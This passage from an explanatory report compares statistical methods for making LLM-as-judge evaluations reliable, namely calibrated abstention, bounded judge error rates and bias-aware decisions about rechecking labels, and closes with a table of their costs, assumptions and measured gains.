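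On 5,200 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the system met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random trials and decided 63% of the items. GPT-4 alone, with no option to abstain, agreed with people on about 78% of them. When Jung and colleagues chose the loosest threshold that reached 85% on the calibration set, without allowing for chance, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of trials.

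The system also met its targets in more than 90% of trials when the calibration set and the new items came from different chatbots, though it decided fewer items (55% at the 85% target). This is reassuring, but the guarantee does not cover a change of chatbot.

Human calibration makes a large difference when a judge has stable errors. In the earlier example with three kinds of item, no number of repeated runs could raise the accuracy of the retained labels above 88.9%. If a developer required 95% accuracy, almost certainly no threshold would pass, so the labels would not be certified. The procedure cannot correct the stable errors, but an ordinary agreement filter would keep most of the labels.

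Certifying a high level of agreement requires many human labels. Even if a single judge makes no mistakes on the calibration items that pass the threshold, certifying 95% agreement takes 45 such items, and certifying 99% takes 230.

The undecided items still differ from the rest. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90% of them chose the majority answer on the items the system decided, compared with 82% on those it left undecided. Annotators answering at random would score between 69% and 75% on this measure, because with so few votes some majority always forms. The system therefore tends to leave out contested items. A developer may want this from a judge, but it narrows a benchmark, as deleting split items does. Dorner and colleagues add that abstaining can bias comparisons between models if the judge abstains more on some models' outputs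 than on others'.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

When human labels are scarce, estimates of a judge's sensitivity and specificity can be far off by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by restricting both to a plausible range. Within that restriction, its method looks for the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that together best fit all the human and judge labels.

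The human labels also set the ranges within which the method keeps the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. In the example with 200 human labels, the judge flagged 23 of 26 unsafe outputs and 19 of 174 safe ones, so the method's default setting would keep sensitivity between about 78% and 93% and the false-alarm rate between about 9% and 14%. More human labels would narrow both ranges.

Restricting the range makes the estimate steadier but can bias it if the true error rates lie outside that range. When unsafe outputs are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. If 10% of outputs are unsafe, a one-point mistake in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate about nine times as much as a one-point mistake in sensitivity. Shen and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers fixed error rates, so the evidence for their recommended ranges comes from experiments.

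One of these experiments used human safety labels for responses by Alpaca-7B, an older open model, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than the best existing methods achieved, including PPI++. A version that groups outputs into three bands by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each band lowered the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarcest. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, these reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The larger reduction from using separate bands is consistent with the earlier point that a judge's error rates on confident labels do not apply to its uncertain ones.

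### Deciding whether to check a label again

The methods for correcting a rate don't change individual labels. *JABER*, the method that treats shared bias as a possible explanation for agreement, chooses what to do with one label at a time: accept it, ask another judge to inspect it, obtain a fresh label, send the item to a final arbiter, or leave it unresolved. It assigns a penalty to each check, wrong label and unresolved item, then looks several steps ahead and picks the action with the lowest expected total penalty.

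An invented example shows why shared bias changes the decision. A label has a 70% chance of being correct. A judge normally supports a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. But there is a 50% chance that the judges share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, that favours this label. If they do, each judge supports it 98% of the time if it is correct and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Two judges inspect the label and both support it.

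The estimated chance that the label is correct is 97% with a method that ignores the bias and 85% with one that accounts for it. After five supporting judgments, the estimates are 99.96% and 90%.

Suppose that a wrong label costs 100 units and that an arbiter who is right 97% of the time costs five. Sending the item to the arbiter has an expected cost of eight, which is five for the arbiter plus three for the 3% chance of a wrong label. After two supporting judgments, a developer who ignores the bias would accept the label, because the expected cost of doing so appears to be about three. It is actually about 15, so the arbiter is the better choice.

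The method needs much more information than the others. Someone has to specify which biases might be present, how strongly each one affects each kind of check and how reliable the checks are. It also assumes that a bias stays the same across all the checks on one item and that arbitration is the most reliable action. In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspection unreliable, *JABER* lowered the expected total cost by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately, and by an average of 10.05% compared with one that planned only one step ahead. In a test with real models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, *JABER* made no labelling errors, and its cost was 2.67% lower than with separate tracking and 16.99% lower than with one-step planning.

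Corrada-Emmanuel points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) that logical consistency cannot show that judges who agree are right, so some information from outside the judges is needed.

### Costs, assumptions and gains

The measured gains are hard to compare directly, because each study used a different baseline.

| Method | Human labels needed | Main assumption | Measured gain |
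|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Random sample | Annotators are right | About 10% false effects with 100 labels, against 30–38% for uncorrected mixed sets |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | Enough safe and unsafe examples | Error rates carry over to the new outputs | Weaker than the newer methods in tests by Shen and colleagues |
| Prediction-powered inference | Random sample of the outputs to be scored | The sample is random | Rarely worth more than 50% extra human labels |
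| Restricted error rates | Random sample, possibly small | The true error rates lie near the chosen range | 9% to 30% lower squared error |
| *Trust or Escalate* | About 500 | Calibration items resemble new ones | 85% agreement on 63% of items, against 78% on all items |
| *JABER* | Checks on individual items, as needed | Known costs, biases and reliabilities | 5% to 10% lower expected cost in simulations |

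Most of these methods have modest computing costs. Compared with running GPT-4 once on every item, Jung and colleagues' system cost about a third less when it simulated one annotator and nearly three times as much when it simulated five. The extra annotators raised the share of decided items only from 61% to 63%.

The number of human labels needed depends on what people label. If a benchmark consists of requests with fixed labels, people can check 200 requests once, and the developer can use those labels to correct every tested model's score. If people have to label each model's responses, they must start again with each new model, because an automated judge's bias can differ from one model to the next. Testing 25 chatbots with 200 human labels each would take 5,000 labels.
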